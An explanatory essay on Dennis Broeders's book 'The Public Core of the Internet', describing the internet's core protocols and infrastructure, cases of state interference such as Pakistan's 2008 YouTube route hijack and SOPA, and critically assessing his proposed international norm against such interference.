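# Dennis Broeders's "The Public Core of the Internet" and its proposed norm against state interference

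## The book and the parts of the internet it wants protected

*The Public Core of the Internet* is a short book on internet policy and diplomacy by the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders. It deals with the shared technology that lets any computer on the internet reach any other, which Broeders calls the public core: the rules for addressing and moving data, the system that finds a website by its name, and the cables and equipment underneath. He argues that the core benefits everyone in the world and that governments increasingly tamper with it for their own purposes. He proposes an international norm that states should not interfere with the core. Such a norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it need not be legally binding.

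### From Dutch advice to English book

Broeders wrote the book at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials), an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament. WRR's *Task and position* describes the council's field as strategic issues with long-term social and political consequences, especially those that cut across policy areas. The council began provisionally in 1972, and an act of 1976 made it permanent. It draws up its own programme after consulting the prime minister.

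At the time, Broeders was a senior research fellow there and professor of Technology and Society at Erasmus University Rotterdam. He led a project team with two other research fellows, Erik Schrijvers and Lisa Vermeer, and the council member Mark Bovens. He has since moved to Leiden, where his chair took effect on 1 January 2021 (Leiden University, 2021).

The argument appeared in three versions within a year. On 31 March 2015 the council presented a Dutch report, WRR's *De publieke kern van het internet*, to Bert Koenders, the minister of foreign affairs. The report, whose subtitle translates as "towards a foreign internet policy", advises the Dutch government to make the internet a foreign policy priority alongside trade, human rights, and peace and security. According to WRR (2015), an English policy brief followed in April, on the eve of the Global Conference on Cyberspace, which the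 Netherlands hosted on 16 and 17 April. The conference brought together governments, companies, civil society and engineers, after earlier rounds in London, Budapest and Seoul, according to the Global Conference on Cyberspace's *Chair's Statement* (2015). In the brief, *The public core of the internet*, Broeders (2015) mostly uses the internet's "backbone" to mean what he elsewhere calls the public core.

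The full English book came last and is a translation and adaptation of the original. Its final chapter sets out an international agenda for internet diplomacy, where the original set out a Dutch one. Amsterdam University Press printed 2015 on the title page, but the open-access library OAPEN lists the same 116 pages as Broeders (2016), *The Public Core of the Internet*, and a reissue under the Routledge imprint as Broeders (2025).

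Governments were arguing about control of the internet well before the book came out. In December 2012 the member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty last negotiated in 1988. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) records that 89 of the 151 member states that sent delegates signed the revised treaty. Another 55 refused, and DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that the United States and other opponents thought the rules would encourage censorship. China, Russia and many Arab states signed, while the EU members, India, Peru and Mongolia did not, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries. Six months later Edward Snowden's disclosures began to show how much of the world's internet traffic the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart were collecting.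 The public reaction was mostly about privacy, but Broeders was more interested in the evidence that the agencies had interfered with the internet's deeper technology. He thought the affair had damaged much of Washington's standing as guardian of an open network.

### One request for www.wrr.nl

The council's website, an example in Broeders (2015), *The public core of the Internet*, shows what the core is made of. Computers on the internet find each other by number, so when someone in the Netherlands types www.wrr.nl into a browser, the Domain Name System (DNS) converts the name into a numerical address, which at the time was 80.95.169.156. The DNS is a look-up system spread over many servers around the world, and no single server holds the whole list.

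The user's computer sends the name to a look-up server, which the internet provider usually runs. That server works through the name from right to left. One of the root servers at the top of the system gives it the location of the .nl servers, one of those gives it the location of the server for wrr.nl, and that server returns the number. Look-up servers store recent answers, so most queries skip some of these steps. The method works only if every name is unique and the servers hold consistent records.

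A chain of mostly private organisations keeps the records consistent. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit corporation, is at the top. It manages the root and decides which top-level domains, such as .com or .shop, may exist. In 2015 it still did part of this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, an arrangement that many other governments resented. Below ICANN, a registry keeps the list of names for each top-level domain. The Dutch organisation SIDN does this for .nl and the American company Verisign for .com. Registrars sell individual names to the public.

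IP addresses are distributed through a separate chain. ICANN allocates large blocks to five regional registries, among them RIPE NCC for Europe and APNIC for Asia. These pass smaller blocks to local registries, which supply the providers, who give each customer an address. IPv4, the version in general use when Broeders wrote, has room for roughly four billion addresses, and ICANN handed out its last blocks in 2011. Its successor, IPv6, has room for about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, but the two versions are not compatible. Until everyone has switched, users need both kinds of address, and a provider gains little by switching early.

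Once the browser has the number, it writes a request for the page using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), the rules by which browsers and other programs ask web servers for pages. The request then passes to TCP/IP, the two protocols at the centre of the system. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) splits data into packets, numbers them, and puts them back in order when they arrive. The Internet Protocol (IP) labels each packet with the addresses of sender and recipient. A request may fit in a single packet, but the page sent back usually needs many.

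Engineers often draw the internet's protocols as an hourglass with IP at the waist. Below IP, data can travel by cable or wirelessly, and above it, an application can use the simpler User Datagram Protocol instead of TCP, but everything has to pass through IP. Voluntary bodies maintain these protocols, chiefly the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose meetings anyone may attend, and, for the web, the World Wide Web Consortium. They cannot impose a protocol, which becomes a standard when networks around the world adopt it.

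The internet consists of many separate networks, most of them in private hands, and each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Routers, the machines that forward traffic, use these announcements to choose where to send each packet next. This process is called routing, and between networks it relies on the Border Gateway Protocol. Two packets from the same page may take different paths. Broeders describes the choice as a search for the most efficient route given current congestion. That is too simple for traffic between networks, where the path also depends on commercial agreements about who carries whose data and at what price, though he mentions such agreements elsewhere in the book. Routers are designed to need only the address label on a packet, and the computers at either end handle the content. Engineers call this the end-to-end principle and speak of a "dumb"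 network.

Physically, the packets travel over the lines of internet service providers and through exchanges where networks pass traffic to one another, such as AMS-IX in Amsterdam, one of the largest. Between continents, they travel through undersea cables that their operators have to maintain. The council's server receives the request and sends the page back the same way. The internet is a "best effort" network, which means that each part carries as much traffic as its bandwidth allows and nobody guarantees speed or quality.

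Computer Emergency Response Teams (CERTs) are groups of technicians who deal with faults and attacks on networks. Countries, universities and large companies have them. If an attacker flooded the council's site with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, a police officer would look for a culprit to prosecute, while a CERT technician would see an overloaded site, for which the quickest remedy may be more bandwidth. CERTs in different countries exchange information about such problems, often informally and on the basis of personal trust between technicians.

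Broeders's name for this whole collection of people, organisations and protocols is "Team Internet". Governments are a minority in it.

### Where the core stops

Broeders uses layers to define which parts of that journey belong to the public core. He compares four academic models of the internet, which have between three and eight layers each, and reduces them all to three layers.

The bottom layer is physical and belongs to the core. It consists of the cables and equipment that make data transfer possible. The top layer is the social and economic internet that people see, where they talk, trade and argue over what should be allowed. Broeders places this layer, including all content, outside the core. Even an important newspaper website or social network is excluded, though the system that carries it is covered. The book therefore discusses censorship and surveillance only where they interfere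 with that system.

The core is hardest to define in the middle, or logical, layer, which contains the protocols and standards and the organisations that run them. Only some of this layer is core. Broeders acknowledges that the exact boundaries are hard to determine, that they shift, and that opinions differ, but he gives some clear cases. He includes IP, because nobody can be on the internet without using it, as well as DNS and the routing protocols. He also includes HTTP, because it governs how programs and web servers communicate. He excludes BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing files directly between users, which he calls convenient but without effect on the core infrastructure.

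The last two cases, HTTP and BitTorrent, are harder to reconcile than he suggests. Both run on top of TCP/IP, and packets would still travel if either disappeared. The difference seems to be how much else depends on each. Nearly every website needs HTTP, whereas people who share files could switch to another program. That test is sensible, but dependence is a matter of degree, and Broeders never says how much is enough. His diagram of the TCP/IP family lists twelve core protocols, including those for e-mail and file transfer, as well as Ethernet, which connects machines on a local network. Elsewhere he concentrates on just TCP/IP and DNS. He singles them out because they embody the values on which the internet rests and because states and companies have targeted them as means of control. The second reason has little to do with how the internet works, and it would let the list grow whenever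 a government found another protocol it could use for control.

ICANN's work is partly technical and partly political. Keeping the root records accurate is technical, and Broeders follows the internet scholars Milton Mueller and Brenden Kuerbis in wanting politics kept out of it. But governments may reasonably have views on whether there should be a .xxx domain.

Broeders also leaves the bottom layer of the public core somewhat loosely defined. In some places he would protect the "main protocols" from governments, and in others the "main protocols and infrastructure". The broader wording is more frequent and fits his three layers better, but he does not say whether every privately owned cable or exchange counts. Anyone applying the idea would have to decide this, and later definitions tried to do so by layer and by function.

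### What the core has to deliver

Alongside the list of parts, Broeders gives a list of values, which help show what should be protected where the boundary of the public core is uncertain. He takes three of them from Laura DeNardis, an American scholar of internet governance: universality, interoperability and accessibility. Broadly, the internet should work the same way everywhere, equipment and networks of different makes should be able to exchange data, and people should be able to reach what is on it. All else being equal, a user in Bangalore should have the same internet as one in The Hague or New York.

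Three more values come from information security and concern the data that users send. Confidentiality means private information stays private. Integrity means nobody alters the data, or the system holding it, without authority. Availability means people can use both when they need them.

Broeders asks more of the core for the network values, which he writes must be *guaranteed*, than for data security, whose aims the core has to *facilitate*. The summary in WRR's *The public core of the internet* (2015) keeps the distinction, with "supported" as the weaker verb. The distinction is fair, because the engineers who wrote the early protocols gave little thought to malicious users, and the end-to-end principle left security largely to the computers at the edges. Ordinary IP does not encrypt anything, so users and websites mostly add confidentiality themselves, using common encryption standards,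 and the core has to carry the encrypted data intact.

In everyday terms, Broeders considers the internet "broken" when people can no longer assume that the data they send will arrive, that they can find the sites they are looking for, and that those sites will be accessible. A routing failure would undermine the first assumption, and a corrupted DNS the second. A network that usually works but sometimes sends people to the wrong address would also count as broken.

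No single organisation is responsible for upholding any of this. ICANN, the standards bodies, the exchanges and the providers each look after a part. Broeders considers this a difficult starting point when parties with narrower political and economic interests are demanding a bigger role.

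## Why Broeders calls the core a global public good, and how states damage it

Broeders's argument for protecting the core, in the WRR book, comes down to four steps:

1. Everyone benefits from a working core, whichever country they live in.
2. The benefit lasts only if many parties cooperate to maintain it.
3. A state that interferes with the core keeps the gain for itself, while users everywhere share the cost.
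4. States should therefore hold back.

"Public" means that the core affects everyone or needs to be open to everyone, not that governments provide it. The core depends on cooperation in dull but necessary work, such as keeping names unique and passing on each other's routes. A government that blocks a website or reads foreign messages benefits at once, while all users, including its own citizens, share the loss of reliability. Broeders adds that the state benefits only in the short run, because the damage eventually harms the state that caused it.

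The conclusion follows from the other three steps only if the shared harm from interference is greater than what states gain by it. Broeders assumes this without trying to measure it.

### Can a good be public if people can be cut off?

Economists call something a pure public good if nobody can exclude others from it and one person's use takes nothing from another's. The internet clearly does not meet the first condition. Providers disconnect customers who do not pay, and in 2011 the Egyptian government shut down the country's networks for several days during the uprising against President Mubarak. Economists therefore often class the internet as a club good, which benefits only members, as subscription television does.

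Broeders accepts that exclusion is possible and calls the core an "impure" global public good, a label he also applies to infrastructure in general. He notes that engineers designed the internet's protocols to include any user and any network, and that operators have repeatedly expanded capacity, so newcomers need not crowd out existing users. He repeats this argument in a later essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, where he stresses that the label covers only a subset of protocols and infrastructure.

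That restriction supports Broeders's argument more than the appeal to the engineers' values does. Egypt could cut its citizens off from the network, but it could not withdraw TCP/IP from the rest of the world. Still, designing the core to include everyone does not make exclusion impossible. Some parts of the core are also scarce, since two organisations cannot both own the same domain name, and IPv4 addresses have run short.

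The argument can still hold, because it requires only that damage to the core affect people who had no part in causing it. That can happen whether the core is a pure public good or a club good.

### Governance of the internet: addresses and ICANN

Broeders borrows a distinction from DeNardis to sort the threats to the core. Governance *of* the internet means running the infrastructure, for example by handing out addresses or agreeing on a protocol. Governance *using* the internet means using that infrastructure to control content or behaviour, for example by ordering a provider to make a website unreachable. Most control of content does not affect the core. A court that orders a newspaper to delete an article, for example, does not change the DNS or the routing system.

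One of Broeders's worries about internet governance was the slow move to IPv6. In November 2014 Belgium had the highest adoption rate, at 29 percent, followed by the United States at 10.2 percent, and in some parts of the world it was zero. Engineers had warned about a shortage of addresses as early as 1990. DeNardis attributes the delay to their expectation that users would upgrade for the good of the network, which was more plausible when the network was small. Broeders calls it a collective action problem, because everyone would gain if everyone switched but nobody gains much by switching first. Governments could do little except plead and offer incentives. Meanwhile, providers made several users share one address, and companies traded unused IPv4 addresses, which he thought was making the internet less stable. He suspected that only a crisis would speed up the switch.

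Adoption has since risen considerably without one. According to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), the share of users who reach Google over IPv6 hit 50 percent for the first time in April 2026. APNIC's own worldwide estimate was 42 percent, probably because it weights each economy by its number of internet users. APNIC attributes the slow pace to money. Established providers wanted a return on their IPv4 networks, whereas newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, could save by building on IPv6 from the start. The internet still runs on both versions, with much translation equipment in between, so the problem has shrunk but remains. State interference did not cause it, and a norm against interference would not have solved it.

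Broeders was also worried about who would supervise ICANN after the United States gave up its oversight. In March 2014, the US government announced that it intended to end its contract with the corporation, though it had renewed the contract after a similar announcement before. He thought the withdrawal made sense, since nearly every country now depended on the internet, but he feared that governments would turn the management of the DNS into a political contest and make sites harder to find. In July 2014, for example, the French Senate proposed making ICANN answer to a World Internet Council, whose members would be appointed by UN member states. Broeders considered this better than the influence of a single state but expected it mainly to give governments more power.

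The council was never created, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016), from the Commerce Department agency that had supervised ICANN, records that a federal court in Texas had refused to stop the change. Four US states had sued, and some American lawmakers feared that authoritarian governments would take over. In practice the work stayed close to where it was. According to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016), an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers took over the central record-keeping, known as the IANA functions. Verisign continued to maintain the root zone file, now under a direct contract with ICANN, as NTIA reported.

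The technical record since then is good. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive clean audit of the cryptographic key that protects the root records, for the period to 30 November 2025. CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* reports that a committee that reviewed the distribution of addresses in 2025 found no significant problems. The committee noted one lapse, in the service that turns addresses back into names, which met its targets only 80 percent of the time. These checks found nothing like the disorder that Broeders thought possible, though they measure accuracy and punctuality and would not necessarily detect political pressure.

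### Pakistan's block on YouTube

Most of the evidence that states harm the core comes from governance using the internet, and the clearest example was an accident. In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered providers to block YouTube because of material it considered blasphemous. Pakistan Telecom tried to comply by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses, but the announcement spread to networks outside Pakistan.

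RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what happened from routing data. YouTube normally announced 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses. The number after the slash shows how many of the 32 bits in each address are the same throughout the block, so a higher number means a smaller block. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom began to announce 208.65.153.0/24, a block of 256 addresses inside YouTube's that included all three addresses of youtube.com.

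When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the more specific one, which here was Pakistan Telecom's. Its upstream provider, PCCW Global, passed the route on to other networks. According to CircleID, a news site on internet infrastructure, PCCW had not checked whether its customer was entitled to announce those addresses. In RIPE NCC's data, the false route reached its widest spread within about two minutes, and routers around the world were sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

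YouTube announced the same /24 block at 20:07. Routers now had two equally specific routes to choose from, and many chose the one with the shorter path, so Pakistan Telecom still attracted some of the traffic. Eleven minutes later YouTube split the block into two more specific /25 announcements of 128 addresses each, but fewer networks received them. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

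Broeders writes that YouTube became inaccessible across the entire internet. The routing data are not enough to confirm this, and RIPE NCC cautions that they do not show how many sites had their traffic diverted. He also describes a change to "the routing protocol", which is slightly inaccurate because Pakistan Telecom sent a false announcement through a protocol that worked as designed. The incident still harmed the core, because for a little over two hours part of the routing system misdirected traffic from people far outside Pakistan.

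The harm was also narrow and unintended, and a private company could have stopped it at the first step. RIPE NCC notes that network operators can keep such announcements from spreading by configuring their equipment properly. Government restraint would therefore remove one cause of such failures, but careless or malicious network operators could still cause them.

### SOPA, PIPA and blocking through the DNS

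The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) were US bills to fight copyright infringement that Congress considered in 2011 and early 2012. They would have let the government make infringing websites, including foreign ones, unreachable through the DNS. A look-up server under such an order would refuse to give the correct address for a listed name, even though the site was still running.

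The technical objection was that people would no longer be able to rely on the answers they got from the DNS. Internet pioneers wrote to Congress that both bills risked fragmenting the system. Blocking a domain could also cut off unrelated sites and e-mail services that shared it, and Broeders mentions incidents in which authorities accidentally blocked tens of thousands of subdomains. Anyone determined to reach a blocked site could still type its numerical address or switch to a look-up server not subject to the order, so on this account the bills would have done little to stop piracy.

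On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia, Reddit and other sites blacked out their pages in protest, and supporters dropped the bills. The core was therefore not harmed, and the damage the bills would have done can only be predicted. Blocking at American look-up servers would have left the root records intact and would not by itself have changed the answers that users elsewhere received. The engineers' warning is most convincing when applied to precedent. If many countries blocked sites this way, each with its own list, the same name would lead to different places depending on where the user was, and the internet would lose the universality that Broeders wants guaranteed.

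The case also fits his third step less neatly than the other cases do. The main beneficiary would have been the entertainment industry, which had lobbied hard for such laws, so the state would have used its power to serve a private interest. Broeders treats this as an example of regulatory capture, where an industry in effect writes the rules.

### Weakened encryption and hoarded software flaws

Intelligence agencies have deliberately worked against internet security. Snowden's disclosures indicated that the National Security Agency had tried to build weaknesses into encryption standards issued by another US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Software makers in many countries follow these standards, so a weakness in one ends up in products worldwide, and anyone else who finds it can exploit it.

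Agencies and military units do something similar with flaws in software. They look for or buy flaws unknown to the manufacturer, called zero-day vulnerabilities, and keep them secret for later use in espionage or sabotage. By the time Broeders wrote, companies were openly selling such flaws to governments. As long as a flaw stays secret, the manufacturer cannot repair it, and criminals or a hostile state may discover it too. Broeders relies on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that everyone uses the same software, so an agency that leaves foreign networks open to attack also leaves its own country's networks open.

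This is the closest of the four cases to the argument's third step. The agency gets the intelligence while every user of the product carries the risk. That risk can last for years, whereas the YouTube hijack was over in an evening. The practice also undermines other parts of the same government, since both the United States and Britain had made fighting cybercrime a priority.

Harm to the *core* is less certain. Most software flaws are in programs on people's computers and phones, which Broeders's layers leave outside the core. A secret flaw in a word processor is bad for security, but packets still arrive and names still lead to the right addresses. A weakened encryption standard is a stronger example, because the core is supposed to support confidentiality and Broeders's list of core protocols includes one for encrypting IP traffic. A flaw in the software of routers or DNS servers would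 also be a stronger example. Broeders tends not to distinguish these cases and speaks of damage to the "collective Internet infrastructure", which makes the threat to the core look larger than his own definition allows. The agencies' secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how large the threat is.

### National routing and data storage

After the Snowden disclosures, several governments looked for ways to keep their citizens' data out of American hands. Brazil planned an undersea cable to Europe that would bypass the United States. Germany's governing parties promised to "regain technological sovereignty", and in February 2014 Angela Merkel and François Hollande discussed a European network that would keep as much data as possible on European servers. Some plans required companies to store data domestically, and others required the data to travel only over domestic lines. China and Iran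 had long held similar ambitions, mainly to control what their populations could see.

Storage rules have little direct effect on the core, although they are awkward for cloud services, which move data to wherever they have spare capacity. Routing rules affect the core more directly because they restrict the paths that networks may choose. American companies and politicians warned that such plans would break up the internet. Broeders considers this exaggerated and notes that many who made the claim stood to lose business. Networks can keep local traffic local without impairing the infrastructure. He sees a problem only if governments force people to use local services by blocking the routes to others.

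This is a sensible place to draw the line. Commercial agreements already influence the path a packet takes, so a preference for domestic lines is consistent with how the system works. A new cable between Brazil and Europe would, if anything, give the network a spare route. The European and Brazilian plans that Broeders describes had not damaged the core, and he notes that some of them had quietly disappeared from the agenda. But if a government closed the routes to the outside, its citizens could no longer reach the same internet as everyone else.

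He also doubted that the plans would stop surveillance. Intelligence agencies share data, and Britain, then an EU member, belonged to the same intelligence alliance as the United States. He thought encryption would do more, because it makes bulk collection expensive and forces agencies to choose their targets.

### Why small harms could add up

Broeders concedes that the damage to the core has so far been "mostly incidental", by which he apparently means isolated incidents. The four cases support this, since one caused a brief failure, one never became law, one mostly affected software outside the core, and one consisted largely of plans. His argument therefore depends on what would happen if many more states interfered, and he expected more of them to have the technical means within about five years.

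An invented example shows how states could all end up worse off by each pursuing its own gain. Suppose each of 100 states gains 5 points by interfering with the core, and each act of interference takes 0.1 points from every state, including the one responsible. A state that interferes alone ends up with 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, while the other 99 lose only 0.1 each, which they may hardly notice. If all 100 interfere, each gains 5 but loses 100 × 0.1 = 10, and ends up at −5 instead of the zero it would have had with no interference.

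No state can escape this by holding back on its own. If the other 99 interfere, a state that holds back ends at −9.9 points, compared with −5 if it joins in. Whatever the others do, a state is 4.9 points better off if it interferes. Restraint by a few states would therefore not be enough, which is why Broeders wants states to agree on it together.

The result depends on the numbers, however. If each act harmed every state by only 0.01 points, universal interference would leave each state 5 − 1 = 4 points ahead, and states would have no collective reason to stop. Nobody has measured the real harm, and the four cases are too few and too different to estimate it from. States also differ in how much they can gain. With the original harm of 0.1 points per act, a state with a powerful intelligence agency that gained 12 points by interfering would still be 2 points ahead after all the others had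 joined in. The damage may come back to that state too, as Broeders claims, but this would not give it a selfish reason to prefer restraint.

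## The proposed norm, the diplomatic agenda and the objections to them

Since a state gains little by holding back alone, Broeders wants governments to commit to restraint together. In the WRR book he recommends an international standard under which the core "must be safeguarded against intervention by governments". He uses "standard" and "norm" interchangeably and does not mean a technical standard such as TCP/IP.

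### How much the norm forbids

Broeders's strictest wording makes the main protocols a "neutral zone" in which governments may not interfere for the sake of their national interests. Elsewhere he asks only for protection from "improper" interference. The council's chairman, André Knottnerus, uses both "neutral zone" and the milder word "unwarranted" in one paragraph of the preface. The WRR policy brief is also inconsistent. The recommendation in its summary contains "unwarranted", but the almost identical one in the main text does not. WRR (2015) used "unwarranted interference" when it announced the brief, and by 2017 Broeders had added "unwarranted" when restating the book's recommendation.

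Under the strict wording, a government that tampers with the DNS breaks the norm whatever its reasons. The milder wording allows it to defend itself by giving reasons, which governments nearly always have. Pakistan's government thought blasphemy justified its order to block YouTube, and the sponsors of SOPA thought copyright infringement justified their bill.

Someone would therefore have to judge which interference is warranted, and Broeders names no court or other body to do it. He expects national parliaments and courts to oversee compliance, so each state would be the first to judge its own conduct. Other governments could then use the norm to criticize a state, even one that had never accepted it.

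The strict wording also has a gap, because it covers only interference that serves national interests. A government that made its providers filter out false route announcements would be interfering with routing in a way that benefits users everywhere. Exempting such cases is sensible, but motives are hard to prove, and one measure can serve both the state and the network. In 2017 Broeders came closer to a workable test when he tied "unwarranted" to whether interference damages the core's ability to move data and find names, because outsiders can at least sometimes observe such effects.

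Broeders wants governments to first draft the norm and promote it through UN bodies and regional organisations such as the Council of Europe, ASEAN and the African Union. A broader set of rules might follow later. He would not begin with a treaty, because he expects the negotiations to produce only the weakest terms that all states would accept. He also thinks a norm about infrastructure can succeed where direct regulation of intelligence agencies would fail, because states regard their agencies as a sovereign matter. The norm would limit what the agencies may do without mentioning them. Governments would presumably notice this, so the indirect approach may make the talks easier to start but does not remove the conflict of interest.

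### Why states would hold back

Broeders takes his ideas about restraint from the Canadian political scientist Ronald Deibert, who calls his approach distributed security. Liberal states protect freedom at home by dividing power so that nobody can easily abuse it, and Deibert wants to apply the same three principles to the internet:

- **Mixture:** several parties deliberately share the work of governing it.
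- **Division:** none of them can control it without the cooperation and consent of the others.
- **Restraint:** checks and balances limit what governments, police forces and intelligence agencies can do.

The technical community already works partly this way, since engineers and network operators solve serious problems together without a hierarchy. The principles are harder to apply between states. Treaties and international courts exist, but Broeders notes that no authority consistently monitors whether states obey the law.

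Restraint is hardest to secure in national security, where Broeders writes that it has little or no chance without enough counterpressure from other parties with powers and responsibilities of their own. Engineers, companies and users supplied that pressure against SOPA and PIPA, but he saw almost no organised equivalent after the Snowden disclosures. He proposes that states restrain themselves and collectively establish and monitor the norm. He asks how they should monitor it but does not answer the question.

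Self-interest is meant to motivate states to support this agenda. In 2010 the council introduced the term "extended national interest" for areas where a state's own interest coincides with the protection of a global public good. The Netherlands, for example, hosts the AMS-IX exchange, and estimates Broeders cites put the country's internet economy at between 4 and 5.3 percent of GDP, so a failure of the core would be expensive for it. He expects more countries to be in the same position as they move more of their economies online.

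This explains why the Dutch government might campaign for the norm, but it is less persuasive for a state with a powerful intelligence agency. The parts of that state's government that want a secure internet can appeal to the extended national interest, but the agency can also claim to be defending the nation.

Broeders thinks small states are well placed to take the lead. Large powers can benefit from vague rules that leave them room to manoeuvre, whereas small states depend more on clear rules and persuasion. He cites Ireland, a country without nuclear weapons, whose proposal in the UN General Assembly began the process that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This shows that a small state can put restraint on the agenda, but it is weaker evidence that large states will accept restraint. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while others gave up the option,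 whereas Broeders's norm would require the most restraint from the states that are already ahead.

### The diplomatic agenda

Broeders also wants governments to separate two aims that are both called cybersecurity: internet security, which means keeping the network healthy for everyone who uses it, and national security, which means protecting one state. That state may treat the internet as both a source of threats and a tool. Police work against cybercrime falls somewhere between the two aims.

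In practice this means keeping CERTs separate from intelligence services and the military. If foreign technicians suspect that a CERT passes what it learns about software flaws to an agency that hoards them, they have good reason to stop sharing information with that CERT. Yurie Ito of Japan's CERT warned in 2013 that trust could break down if others saw the teams as tools of competition between states.

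CERT technicians and national security officials also think differently about risk. The technicians can weigh a security measure's cost against its benefit and accept some remaining risk, while the officials often try to rule an event out altogether, almost regardless of cost. Broeders thinks the officials' approach makes escalation more likely. He wants the separation to hold even during a crisis, and even when agencies are short of money and qualified staff. A UN expert group took up part of the idea in 2015, when it urged states not to harm one another's CERTs or use their own for malicious purposes.

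This is the most practical item on the agenda, because a government can start at home without waiting for others. It is still difficult. The Netherlands had made its government CERT part of a National Cyber Security Centre when the national coordinator for counterterrorism had the main responsibility for cybersecurity.

Broeders wanted diplomats to look for allies among "swing states", which had no firm position on how the internet should be run. Western countries had been in the minority in the Dubai vote of 2012, and he saw little point in talking mainly to governments that already agreed. The researchers Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus had identified thirty swing states from their votes in Dubai and from criteria such as degree of democracy, membership of international organisations and the size of their digital economies. Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea were among them.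 Much of the internet's future growth would also come from outside the West. In 2012, 78.6 percent of people in the United States were online, compared with 27.5 percent in Asia and 15.6 percent in Africa.

The strategy makes sense for a norm that depends on wide acceptance. But some swing states, though undecided about who should run the internet, were likely to want the cyber espionage capabilities that the United States already had. Broeders answers that Western governments should follow the norm themselves, since they can hardly ask others to leave the core alone while they tamper with it.

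He also wants governments to treat companies such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Huawei as parties to diplomacy. He finds it odd that Western countries hold human rights dialogues with authoritarian governments but not with the companies on which privacy and free communication depend. After the Snowden disclosures, some of these companies began to resist governments by improving their encryption, and Microsoft went to court to avoid handing the US government data it stored in Ireland. Broeders sees this as a first move towards the counterpressure that distributed security requires, although he thinks much of it was an attempt to win back customers.

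Governments have some power over the companies too, but they use it slowly. The European Commission fined Microsoft the equivalent of $860 million for breaking competition law, but the proceedings took so long that the fine came too late to help Microsoft's competitors. Broeders warns that listening to company lobbyists is not the same as conducting diplomacy with the companies.

Internet providers, search engines and cloud services need clearer rules about what governments may ask of them. Broeders says they can respond to pressure by complying, resisting, or blocking material in advance, without a formal request. He rejects blocking in advance because it puts decisions about lawful speech in private hands, outside public oversight. He accepts that companies will sometimes comply and sometimes resist, and thinks it would be a problem if they always did one or the other.

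Broeders takes as his framework the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which grew out of the work of John Ruggie, the UN's special representative. Governments could adapt the principles to internet companies and start a similar process on the responsibilities of both toward the public core. This is the least developed part of the agenda. Broeders does not say which orders a provider should refuse because they would damage the core, though SOPA would have been an obvious example.

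Non-governmental organisations attended the UN's internet summits of 2003 and 2005 in large numbers but had little influence on the final texts, and Broeders expected states to give them even less room in future. He still wanted governments to consult them and engineers on how a proposed policy would affect the network.

### An undefined core

Broeders debated the idea at conferences for the next two years and answered the main criticisms in *Defining the protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (Observer Research Foundation, 2017). A journal version, *Aligning the international protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (Broeders, 2017), followed the same year. One criticism was that states could not promise to protect the core without knowing what it included. Broeders conceded that the 2015 report had contained no blueprint and offered two ways to define the core.

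One definition divides the public core into three layers. The logical layer includes TCP/IP, the DNS and the routing protocols. The physical layer includes DNS servers and undersea cables, and the organisational layer includes internet exchanges and CERTs. In the book, the organisations shared the middle layer with the protocols. Broeders was confident only about the protocols he listed and admitted that it was less clear where the physical and organisational layers should stop.

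The other definition, based on function, came out of a workshop that the Dutch foreign ministry held with engineers and non-governmental organisations from several countries in The Hague on 11 July 2016, to prepare for UN talks. The participants defined protecting the core as protecting the "general availability and integrity" of the internet's forwarding and naming functions, which are broadly routing and the DNS.

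The functional definition is the better of the two because it gives a reason for including or excluding something. It excludes the awkward case of HTTP, which neither forwards packets nor looks up names, but covers a false route like the one that diverted YouTube's traffic. It covers a cut cable only if the damage affects the network's general availability, so nobody has to decide in advance which cables belong to the core. Broeders acknowledges that states would still have to work out which components are vital to the two functions.

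The definition also leaves out a good deal that worried Broeders in 2015. It covers availability and integrity but omits confidentiality, the third aim of data security in the book. An agency that copies traffic from a cable without disturbing it therefore doesn't violate the norm. Weakening an encryption standard may not violate it either, unless the weakness lets someone disrupt forwarding or naming, even though this was the clearest case of one state gaining at the expense of users everywhere. Broeders defends a minimal definition because more states will support it, and he describes it as a deliberate "lowest common denominator approach", although he had feared that outcome from treaty negotiations.

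He adds that diplomats can manage without exact definitions. The UN expert group's 2015 report repeatedly used the term "critical infrastructure" without defining it, although the participating states understood it differently. Broeders and Sukumar (2024), in *Core concerns*, report that negotiators have closely guarded each state's right to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. That can work for a power grid inside one country, but the comparison is weaker for a shared core. If each state could decide what belonged to the core, a state accused of damaging it could reply that the damaged part had never been included.

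### Cables on sovereign territory

Another objection is that the core is not global, because every server and every cable landing point is in some country and subject to its laws. On this view, a government may do as it likes with the equipment on its own soil.

Broeders replies that the argument does not work for protocols, since TCP/IP has no location. He accepts that it works for much of the equipment but denies that sovereignty gives a state unlimited freedom to harm others. If the United States switched off every DNS root server on its territory, users in other countries would suffer. He suggests several possible legal grounds for a duty to avoid such harm, including telecommunications rules against interference with other countries' networks and the "no harm" principle of environmental law.

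Broeders uses the Rhine as an analogy. Nobody disputes that each stretch of the river belongs to the country it flows through, but a country that dumps poison into it harms those downstream. Switzerland, Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands have therefore accepted a binding convention, overseen by an international commission, to protect the river. They kept their sovereignty but agreed to limit how they use it.

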